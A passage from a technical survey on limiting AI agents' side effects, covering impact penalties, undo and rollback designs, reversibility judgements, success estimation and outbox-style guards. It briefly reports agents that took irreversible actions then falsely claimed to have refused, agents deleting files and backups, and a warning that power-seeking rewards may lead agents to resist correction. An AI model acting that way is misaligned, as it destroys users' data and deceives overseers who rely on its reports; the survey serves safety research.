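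Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm either. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the share that was rightly blocked is unknown.

### When the search finds nothing

A call may have no recorded inverse because it is irreversible, because it changes nothing, or because nobody has written the inverse down. POLAR refuses any change without a recorded inverse. By contrast, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a system that rolls back failed workflows, assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. That assumption is harmless for a search tool, but RAC would treat a payment with no registered refund as if no money had moved. An impact penalty needs POLAR's default for any call that isn't known to be read-only.

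Logging past calls doesn't replace having operations that reverse them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery system that logged each change but had no registered inverses. The system recovered from faults in 43.89% of cases, compared with 42.77% for simply retrying.

Often an inverse cannot be constructed after the call, because the call destroys the information that the inverse would need. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database. Every tool in that system therefore has one part that saves what the inverse will need, one that makes the change, and one that restores the earlier state. For the database, the first part copies its structure and all its rows. Tools built this way make the search unnecessary, but a shell also accepts commands that no tool author has prepared for.

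### How well language models judge reversibility

The obvious way to classify an unlabelled command is to ask a language model whether it can be undone, but there is little evidence on how well this works. No benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether models can tell reversible shell commands from irreversible ones, and the closest studies measure related judgements.

The largest of these, *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), contains 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which trained annotators labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible consequences. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible ones. GPT-4o was the most accurate model without special training, choosing the right label 57.5% of the time on average. The leading models recognised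 fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Extended reasoning made models more accurate overall but also more likely to miss high-risk actions.

Training on the labelled data raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. On kinds of websites that were absent from its training data, it still missed one in three high-risk actions. Many of the errors came from judging a button by its label. For example, models rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it did not yet place the order.

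*From Interaction to Impact* (2024), an older study of phone apps, did include reversibility as a separate category. Accuracy on this and similar detailed categories ranged from 23% to 67% across models. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may do much better.

Two more recent studies, both from July 2026, are less directly relevant. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates shell commands with fixed rules and consults a language model only on borderline cases. This method flagged fewer than 1% of harmless commands. However, it measures danger rather than reversibility, and a command that prints a password can be dangerous without changing anything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, using paired tasks scored so that an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.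 Some agents took an irreversible action, then claimed to have refused.

Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with a critic, a GPT-4o-mini model that reviewed each proposed change in two steps. The critic improved reward in 9 of the 18 combinations, about as often as POLAR, although POLAR scored higher on all the airline tasks. They adapted the critic from a method that checks whether an action fits the user's intent, so this comparison does not measure how well the critic judges reversibility.

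### Asking for the undo command

In an appendix, Kang and colleagues print an older prompt that requires a one-word answer, REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. An operator can't check that answer, and it leaves out the assumptions behind it, such as whether a backup exists. A better prompt requires the model to explain how to undo the command and what has to be true for that to work.

The following design is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. It uses the earlier example of `git clean -fd`, which deletes 400 compiled files and one settings file containing the only copy of a password.

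| What the prompt asks for | A good answer for `git clean -fd` |
|---|---|
| Everything the command will change | 401 files, as listed by the preview command `git clean -nd` |
| The exact commands that would undo it | Run the build, then copy the settings file back from a backup |
| What must be true for the undo to work, with a read-only check for each condition | A backup of the settings file exists; search the backup folder for it |
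| What to save first if a condition fails | Copy the settings file to a folder outside the project |
| Whose permission the undo requires | The agent's own account is enough |
| Any deadline for the undo | None, as long as the backup remains |
| What will still be different afterwards | The times recorded on the files |
| Who could see or act on the change before the undo | Nobody outside the project |

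The model should be free to answer that no undo exists. Otherwise, it may invent one.

The questions about permission and outsiders come from Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for R1. The questions about deadlines and remaining differences follow a suggestion in *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that uses a language model. *NaSh* proposes that online services attach such limits to every response, because some let a customer cancel an action only for a certain time, and others cancel it but keep the payment.

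In the example, the search of the backup folder finds nothing, so the undo would fail. A model could not have determined this from the text of the command alone. The operator's program can now save the settings file first, which makes the command reversible with almost no extra work.

If the environment can be forked, the program can also test the answer before the real command runs:

1. Make two forks, and do nothing in the second.
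2. Run the command in the first fork, followed by the proposed undo.
3. Compare the two forks, using the operator's list of fields that matter.
4. Repeat with fresh forks if the results vary.

Any backup has to be inside the fork or available to it as a read-only copy, so that the test can't damage the original.

If the undo takes N steps and restores the state in a fraction p of trials, R(c; b) is at least about p × γ^N. With γ = 0.99, a two-step undo that always works gives 0.98, so the relative reachability penalty is at most 0.02. If the undo works in only nine out of ten trials, the upper bound on the penalty is about 0.12. A better undo may exist, but it could only lower this bound.

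This test catches the more dangerous error, in which the model proposes an undo that doesn't work, because the forks will differ, provided the comparison covers the fields that changed. If the model overlooks an undo that does work, the command is wrongly flagged as irreversible. Even when the test succeeds, the undo may overwrite work that colleagues have done since the command, and a fork can't show whether an email or payment could be recalled.

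When no undo passes the test, the limit on the penalty rises to 1 regardless of the size of the loss. It may be impossible to restore the 400 compiled files exactly, but losing them matters far less than losing the password. To measure the difference, the operator has to find out which tasks the agent can no longer do.

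## Estimating lost options and future task ability

AUP distinguishes the 400 compiled files from the password by comparing how well the agent could do each auxiliary task after the command and after the no-op. A language-model agent can't learn these values through long practice, and the ratings that Overman and Bayati use instead don't measure ability. The operator therefore has to choose the tasks and estimate the values another way.

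### Choosing the auxiliary tasks

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason to choose tasks that users could plausibly request later. In their model, an agent works towards an uncertain objective until a person reveals the true one. They prove that the best policy until then trades off expected reward against the agent's average ability to achieve the possible objectives, weighted by their probability. If the person reveals the objective with probability p at each step, lost ability gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so an agent that expects a new request soon should be more careful. Their formula also rewards gains in ability. They warn that an agent rewarded this way may stop people from correcting it, which is a reason to keep AUP's absolute value.

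An operator can draw the tasks from a log of past requests, which also shows how common each kind is. But the log misses tasks that are rare but important. A rental company's staff may go a year without asking for a backup to be restored, yet PocketOS lost that option. The log also leaves out work that people do without the agent.

A language model can inspect the project and write tasks for parts that no request has touched, but many of its tasks will be unusable. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about what others know, used a model to write its tasks and kept about one in every 13 attempts, which raised the cost from $0.74 per candidate to $9.70 per accepted task. A model also can't write tasks about things it overlooks. If it mistakes a pointer for an ordinary folder, as the agent that deleted 48,000 files did, it won't write a task that depends on the live data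 behind the pointer.

Random goals worked in the small grids but did less well in SafeLife, where Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random projection of a shrunken image of the board. On boards with random spawners, this version cut side effects by 48% compared with PPO, while the version with a trained autoencoder cut them by 61%. On the task of removing patterns, the random-projection version did no better than PPO. On a computer, random arrangements of bits would be useless as goals because no agent could reach them before or after any command, so the estimated loss would always be zero. Random choices among meaningful operations, such as opening a randomly selected file, would avoid this problem, but they would give each compiled file as much weight as the file with the password.

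Combining the sources may fill these gaps. The log can supply the common tasks and their weights, a person can add a short list of rare but critical tasks, such as restoring a backup, and a model can write tasks to cover what the other two miss.

The future tasks used in the estimate can mostly be simple. Krakovna and colleagues argue that complex future tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both. This reasoning fails when tasks share a limited resource. An agent with $50 left may be able to buy either of two $30 tools but not both, so the set of tasks should include some combined ones.

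Each task also needs a grader, and graders make mistakes. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. A grader that makes the same errors in both futures can't create a false loss, but it makes a real loss look smaller. If it passes 20% of failed attempts, the measured success rate for a task that goes from always possible to impossible falls from 100% to only 20%.

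A pass/fail grader also misses tasks that have become harder but are still possible. Deleting a database index might make every query ten times slower without making any task fail. Dong and colleagues found differences of this size among solutions that had all passed. On one task, one model's median solution made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the median solutions of two others made it 1.3 times as fast. Recording the time or the number of steps would detect this loss and fit AUP better, since discounting already makes late success worth less.

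### Measuring success by running the agent

The most direct estimate comes from running an agent on every auxiliary task in both copies and comparing the success rates. But an agent's results can vary between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another, although the software started in the same state both times.

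Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for this kind of noise. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the success rate over n runs is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the difference in success rate between two copies is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both copies succeed about 70% of the time and each is run n times per task, this is √(0.42/n). For a drop of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.025, so the operator needs n = 0.42/0.025² ≈ 670 runs per copy for each task.

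Even then, if the true drop is 5 points, the measured drop would fall short of the two-standard-error threshold about half the time, because it is as likely to be below the true drop as above it. Detecting a 5-point drop 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs. The table applies the same formula to larger drops, using prices from Dong and colleagues, who found that the median run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost between $0.44 and $2.47 for four of the top agents.

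| Drop in success | Runs per copy, drop equal to two standard errors | Runs per copy, 80% chance of detection | Cost of the two-standard-error version, both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 670 | 1,320 | $590 to $3,310 |
| 10 points | 170 | 330 | $150 to $840 |
| 20 points | 42 | 82 | $37 to $207 |
| 40 points | 11 | 21 | $10 to $54 |

These costs are for one auxiliary task and one command, and long tasks cost far more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), models averaged 94 minutes and $48.4 per task, so 670 runs in each of the two copies would cost about $65,000.

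Complete losses take far fewer runs to detect. If the agent normally connects to the test database 70% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is only 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so five runs are enough to show that deleting the password matters. Studies that compare agents also find that the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. On a single coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect a model upgrade, and roughly 39 to 113 to tell different agents apart.

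Too few runs also inflate the penalty. With ten runs per copy and a 70% success rate, chance alone gives a harmless command an average penalty of about 0.16 per task. Over three tasks, that adds up to almost 0.5, compared with a true penalty of 0.7 for losing the database connection. Comparing two no-action copies again shows how much to subtract.

### Reducing the number of runs

Spreading runs over many tasks and measuring only the average change can reduce the number of runs needed. Miller recommends comparing scores on the same question, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers in paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller than single answers can. But an average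 can hide an important loss. If one task out of 50 falls from 70% to zero, the average falls by only 1.4 points, and a gain elsewhere could cancel it.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Results still varied at temperature 0, partly because the software that runs the models isn't fully deterministic. The runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Changing the temperature can also change what the agent can do. With one simple agent program, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

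The operator also can't safely abandon runs that look unpromising. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied long research tasks and concluded that early signs of uncertainty can't predict failure.

Another option is to count a task as possible if at least one of several attempts succeeds. This is closer to AUP's definition, which is based on how well the agent could do if it acted as well as possible. The result can be much higher than the single-attempt success rate. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of the 100 shell tasks in TBLite in a single attempt on average, and 92.0% in at least one of 32 attempts. Counting any success shows clearly when a task has become impossible but hides smaller losses. If the success rate per attempt falls from 70% to 65%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

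For many tasks, a fixed script can replace the agent. A script that reads the settings file and connects to the database normally gives the same result every time, so one run in each copy is enough. The script may overstate the loss, because an agent might find another way to connect, such as a password stored elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to run the scripts first and use the agent only for tasks whose script fails after the command but not after the no-op. This misses damage that makes a task harder without breaking its script, so the operator should occasionally run the agent on other tasks too.

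### Asking a model to estimate its success

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed at each task would take much less computation. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult software repairs. For each model, one agent attempted the repair and another built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimator could read the project's files but not run the tests. In some trials it made its estimate before the repair, and in others after reviewing the finished code.

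| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after review | AUROC before the repair | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimates were too high and did not separate successes from failures well. Estimates made before the repair seemed slightly more informative than those made afterwards, but the differences could be due to chance. The agents also became less confident while watching a repair, but by about the same amount whether it later succeeded or failed.

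In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues reported the same tendency in newer open-weight models. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. On TBLite, predicted success rates exceeded actual rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

Overconfidence alone doesn't spoil an impact penalty. Suppose a model always overestimates its chance of success by b. Its estimates are then p₀ + b after the no-op and p₁ + b after the command, and the difference is p₀ − p₁, which is correct. The estimate goes wrong if the model misses what the command changed. In the password example, suppose the true chance of connecting to the database falls from 70% to zero:

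| Estimator | After doing nothing | After `git clean -fd` | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| Always 25 points too high | 95% | 25% | 70 points |
| Doesn't check the settings file | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Rates almost everything near 99% | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

The last row resembles Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before the repair averaged 99%. An upward bias can't stay constant when estimates are already close to the 100% maximum.

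Suvarna and colleagues found that models' actual success rates fell by about 10 to 24 percentage points between the easier and the harder benchmark. The models' predictions fell by roughly 80 to 90% as much, so they did recognise that the second set was harder. But they could tell this from the task descriptions. Deleting a password doesn't change the description of any later task, so an estimate based only on the description would show no loss. Individual estimates can also be badly wrong. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none of 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 in 26.

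The estimator therefore has to inspect each copy before answering, as the agents in the February study could. Extra information seems to help in general. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents predicted their own scores more accurately when they knew more about the task.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for bugs, which lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones. That makes the average estimate more accurate, but a uniform shift cancels in a penalty. For Claude Opus 4.5, they fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures. Lowering estimates more on failures than on successes could improve a penalty, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

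### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained models to give better estimates. At every step, the agent states its confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns the reward:

1 − (c − Y)²

The expected reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence c equals its true chance of success p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded runs of household chores, text adventures and online shopping, and AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In a separate experiment, the model trained while doing the chores itself, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

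Some of the improvement on the recorded runs comes from two easy clues, the step number and the length of the model's output. A predictor using only these reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so the model had learned more than these clues. In the live experiments, it mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. Distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task remained harder.

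An impact penalty compares estimates for the same task in two different states, and none of these studies tested that comparison. A model that has learned only that database tasks usually fail would give the same estimate in both states. An operator can test for this by copying a working project several times, deleting from some copies one thing that a known task requires, and checking whether the estimate falls only for the damaged copies. If it doesn't, a low estimated loss is no evidence that a command is harmless.

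### Measuring influence over future states

EELMA, the estimator by Song and colleagues, needs no tasks to grade. It estimates effective empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens later. The quantity is a form of mutual information:

effective empowerment = the average of log₂[P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

Suppose an agent stands before two doors that lead to different rooms and picks each half the time. Knowing which door it picked raises the probability of the room it reaches from 0.5 to 1, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent always picks the left door, knowing its action doesn't change the probability of either room, so its empowerment is 0.

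To handle varied wording, EELMA trains two scoring functions on embeddings of observations and actions. Both learn to distinguish the observation that actually came later from observations from other runs. One takes only the current observation as input, and the other also takes the action. EELMA's estimate is the average difference between their scores, which reflects how much the action helps predict the later observation.

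Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a small grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the answer directly. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When they reworded the observations in the grid game, the typical error was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for direct counting.

They then compared empowerment with task performance in two more realistic environments. In WebArena, which tests agents on sites modeled on real ones, the two had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three types of site but no clear relationship on a shopping site. With only four models per site, even the high correlations are weak evidence. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, larger models had higher empowerment and better results. In its retail tasks, smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up invalid tool calls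 that produced many different error messages.

Empowerment would make a poor penalty for lost options because it depends on what the agent usually does. The agent that always goes left has an empowerment of 0 both before and after someone locks the right-hand door, although it can no longer do any task in the right-hand room. Empowerment can also fall while every move is still possible. It fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting in the grid game. Giving the agent a wide range of tasks in each copy would make its behaviour more varied, but the operator could then measure its success on those tasks directly.

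The original definition of empowerment uses the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, called the channel capacity. This would detect the locked door. Song and colleagues calculated it for their small games, but EELMA doesn't estimate it. Even the maximum counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not anyone needs them. Turner and colleagues also objected in 2019 that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions.

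EELMA may be more useful for detecting gains, which AUP also penalises. Song and colleagues changed a website so that the agent had to find and enter an administrator's login details. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimates contain some error.

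### Learning how close an action comes to a named failure

Unlike EELMA, the method of Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, estimates what would happen if the agent acted as well as possible. It comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep vehicles and robots out of danger. The designer names a set of failure states and a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is safe and negative when it is a failure. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the margin is $50 minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a situation is:

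V = the maximum over policies of the lowest margin the agent will ever reach

If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. Suppose the cart holds $30 of goods, the agent wants to add a $15 item, and delivery costs $10. The margin is $5 after the agent adds the item and −$5 after the delivery charge, so V is −5 and the guard should block the purchase. If the agent could still remove an $8 item before the charge, the lowest margin would be $3 and the purchase would be safe.

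To learn these values, Pandya and colleagues use a version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the best next action:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s′) + γ × min(ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′))

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the text it has seen, and s′ and z′ are the next state and representation. This equation keeps the minimum, where ordinary Q-values add up rewards, because safe steps before or after a failure do not make up for it. Discounting makes repeated updates converge. The learned Q-values can be used to determine when the guard should intervene and to select a replacement action instead of only refusing.

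Pandya and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, in three simulated settings.

| Setting | Failure | Comparison | Success in comparison | Success with the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Removing items from a full cart | Total above $50 at checkout | The same small model, untrained | 62.5% | 87.5% |
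| Advising a simulated driver | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road | The driver without advice | 44.9% | 64.2% |

The driving result is the strongest, and it came close to the 85.2% achieved by a guard with direct access to the car's true position. However, the trained model recognised only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover. The shopping result comes from only eight starting carts. Successes rose from five to seven, and GPT-4o also had seven without special training. In the advice test, the researchers gave the model the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver.

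*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies similar mathematics to a model's internal representations as it writes. The failure set contains text that a classifier rates as offensive, and the learned value predicts whether the current sentence will enter that set. This wouldn't help with `git clean -fd`, because the command can delete a password but its text isn't offensive.

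Both methods resemble relative reachability because they depend on what can still happen from a given state. But an impact penalty is meant to cover losses that nobody thought to list, while a safety value covers only the failures that the designer named. If the failure set is "cart above $50", an agent could delete the customer's order history without changing the margin.

A safety value also has no baseline. If the customer's partner adds a $40 item to the shared cart, the guard has a reason to remove it, because the margin depends on the cart's total, no matter who added the items. Inaction baselines are designed to prevent this interference.

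Safety values could still protect a few options that the agent must never lose, such as having at least one working backup. The designer would define failure as having no working backup and train the guard on copies of the system. Pandya and colleagues point out that training requires a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, and that each guard works only for the failure set it was trained on. A company that later wanted to protect its login keys too would have to retrain the guard.

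## Effects on systems that cannot be copied or restored

An external effect is a change in a system or person outside the environment that the operator can copy and restore. Suppose somebody at the online shop asks the agent to order goods from a supplier. The agent pays the supplier $400 through a payment service, then emails the supplier but attaches the wrong file instead of the order. The supplier receives the names and addresses of 2,000 customers.

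The operator could not have tested these actions in a fork, because a fork would send real payments and emails. Restoring the shop's machine from a backup would remove the email from the sent folder and the payment from the shop's books, but the supplier would still have the money and the addresses.

Restoring the agent can make things worse. Zhai and colleagues point out that a program can always roll back an agent's context by truncating the text, but can only partly roll back the outside world. If an agent has paid an invoice and the program cuts its context back to a point before the payment, the invoice looks unpaid and the agent may pay it again.

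### Four obstacles

| Obstacle | In the example | What the operator cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The remote state is hidden | The payment service returns only "accepted" | Compare the full state before and after |
| The remote system cannot be forked | There is only one payment network | Run the future in which the agent did nothing |
| Other people act on the result | The supplier packs and ships the goods | Restore the old state without affecting their work |
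| Nobody can recall disclosed information | The supplier has read the addresses | Restore the old state at all |

Each obstacle can occur without the others. A shared document may be fully visible and easy to copy, but restoring an old version erases whatever colleagues have written since. If an agent prints a password on a public page of the operator's own website, the operator can inspect, fork and restore the site, but anyone who has read the page still knows the password. Distinguishing the obstacles is useful because a remedy for one often doesn't address another.

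### How the penalties score a disclosure

Both penalties can detect the payment, because the shop has $400 less to spend and the agent can no longer make some purchases. But after sending the email, the agent can look up customers, take orders and pay suppliers exactly as before. If these are the auxiliary tasks, AUP gives the disclosure a penalty of 0.

AUP can fail to penalize a disclosure that harms customers because it measures the agent's own abilities. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that several methods for avoiding side effects reward an agent for preserving its own ability to complete tasks. AUP does penalize a disclosure that weakens the agent's position. For example, if the agent tells a supplier the highest price the shop would pay, it becomes worse at the auxiliary task of negotiating a low price.

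Relative reachability also gives the email a penalty of 0 if the state covers only the shop's records and the designer ignores the sent folder. The penalty can reflect the disclosure only if the state also includes whether the supplier knows the addresses. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent can reach every arrangement of the shop's own records. Before the email, it can reach all states, since it could send the addresses later. Afterwards, it cannot reach the half of the states in which the supplier doesn't know them, so the penalty is 0.5.

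But if the state has a similar entry for the delivery date, telling the supplier the date gets the same penalty of 0.5. The penalty also grows too slowly with each disclosure. Disclosing two facts makes three quarters of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75, so all further disclosures together can add at most 0.25. An agent that has leaked two facts therefore has little reason to protect the rest.

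The designer can reduce both problems by giving each fact its own weight and adding up the losses. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* proposes a damage score that could be a starting point, based on how sensitive a resource is, how far the damage spreads and what recovery costs. In its pilot test of 80 scenarios, one agent did 89 times as much damage as another that fell for the same share of attacks. The designer still has to judge how sensitive each fact is and who might learn it, including anyone to whom the supplier forwards the email.

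*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, uses the term "epistemic side effects" for unintended changes to what others know or believe. These include lost knowledge as well as disclosures. For example, an agent that moves a shared folder leaves colleagues with a false belief about where their files are. A later paper by Klassen and colleagues, *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), extended a reinforcement learning method for avoiding physical side effects so that it also avoids some epistemic ones in certain cases.

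*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds the expected future rewards of others in the environment to the agent's own reward, with an adjustable weight, and tests this in gridworlds. If a shop's agent disclosed customers' addresses to a supplier, this method could in principle detect the harm, but somebody would have to estimate how much worse off each customer is when the supplier has their address.

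### Undoing a change after somebody else has made one

Other people's changes complicate undoing an agent's edits, even on systems that the operator can fully restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague made a later edit, and a program then tried to undo only the agent's edit. Each file had four versions, which differed only in character set and line endings.

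| Undo method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved file | Erased the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | Erased the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left both edits in place, 4 of 4 | Left the colleague's version in place, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Left the colleague's version in place, 4 of 4 |

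A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. It can then separate the agent's changes from later ones, unless they overlap.

Suppose an agent undoes its changes to a file by restoring a saved copy, and this erases an edit that a colleague made in the meantime. A penalty measured against the starting state would not count the lost edit, because the file is back to how it began. The penalty would count it if the baseline were instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, since that baseline includes the colleague's edit.

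The same problem appeared in a SQLite database. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. In both tests, the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In Git, the usual undo command removes the most recent commit (a saved set of changes). If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, again in both tests. A guard that first checked whether anything had changed prevented both losses, but left the agent's change in place for a person to deal with.

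A more selective guard worked for single database rows. The program saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This kept later changes to that row and to others. The database's own rollback command could not undo the agent's changes because the tool committed each one before returning a result.

### Undoing a change when some of the state is hidden

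An undo can also fail because the affected state is easy to overlook. While a merge of two branches is unfinished, Git keeps marker files that record what it is merging. Making a commit completes the merge and removes the markers. In both of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, applying the documented undo after the commit restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers. Comparing the project's files would have shown no difference, although Git no longer had any record that a merge was in progress.

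Another test was whether people could recover a draft after an agent closed the browser tab containing it. The table shows what reopening the tab restored.

| Draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, never saved | Everything | Everything | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved by the page after every edit | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Plain text box, saved by the page after the first edit only | Everything | Everything | First edit only |
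| Rich-text editor, never saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page's address afresh instead lost the unsaved drafts in all three browsers. The test setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the browser had a visible window, so the browsers themselves may not explain every difference. Still, closing a tab can be fully reversible or can destroy the draft, and an agent can't tell which from the tool's name.

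Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for failures, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. In every test with a colleague, the colleague finished before the undo began. A colleague who saves between the guard's check and the undo might still lose work.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same problem with software agents that change their own settings, tools and files. In each of 300 tasks, the agent made one change, a second legitimate change followed, and the program tried to undo only the first.

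| Undo method | Successes when the second change was to a different part | Successes when the second change was to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring a full snapshot never worked, because it always removed the second change too. Restoring only the affected values worked every time when the two changes were in different parts, but in only about half the tasks when they were in the same part, such as an ordered list. The model's undo programs never succeeded where this simpler method failed. An operator who can save the affected values is therefore better off restoring them than asking a model to write an undo.

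In a separate set of 600 tasks, a model proposed 478 useful changes, and its undo failed for 197 of them. Several methods that gave the model feedback on its mistakes repaired none of these failures while it could use only the original undo operations. With additional operations for ordered lists, files and network connections, it repaired 180, though the changes themselves stayed the same. Relative reachability depends on what the agent can do, so better undo operations legitimately lower the penalty, because the agent can reverse more.

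Sah and colleagues show why one successful trial is weak evidence that an undo works. Deleting a setting undoes the agent's change if the setting is new, but not if the agent overwrote an old value. When they tested undo programs from 20 different starting states instead of 2, the false-positive rate fell from 16.8% to zero. The stricter test also rejected some reliable undo programs, and the share of tasks that ended with an acceptable undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. The experiments did not include other companies' services, and Sah and colleagues say irreversible effects need compensation rather than an undo.

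### Holding external effects back

Few agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 had any rollback mechanism, even though the reviewers had searched specifically for work on rollback, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo a completed payment or a deletion in another system.

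When an effect would be hard to undo, the operator can delay it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one unit:

1. It makes changes to files in a private copy, which the agent can see but nobody else can.
2. It puts emails, payments and other outgoing actions in an outbox without sending them.
3. It records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones.
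4. Before anything becomes final, it checks all the pending changes and messages together.
5. If they pass, it applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

In the shop, the email would wait in the outbox with a record that its attachment came from the customer table. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks routine on its own, but a record of the data's source connects the message to the key, even if the summary doesn't quote the key exactly.

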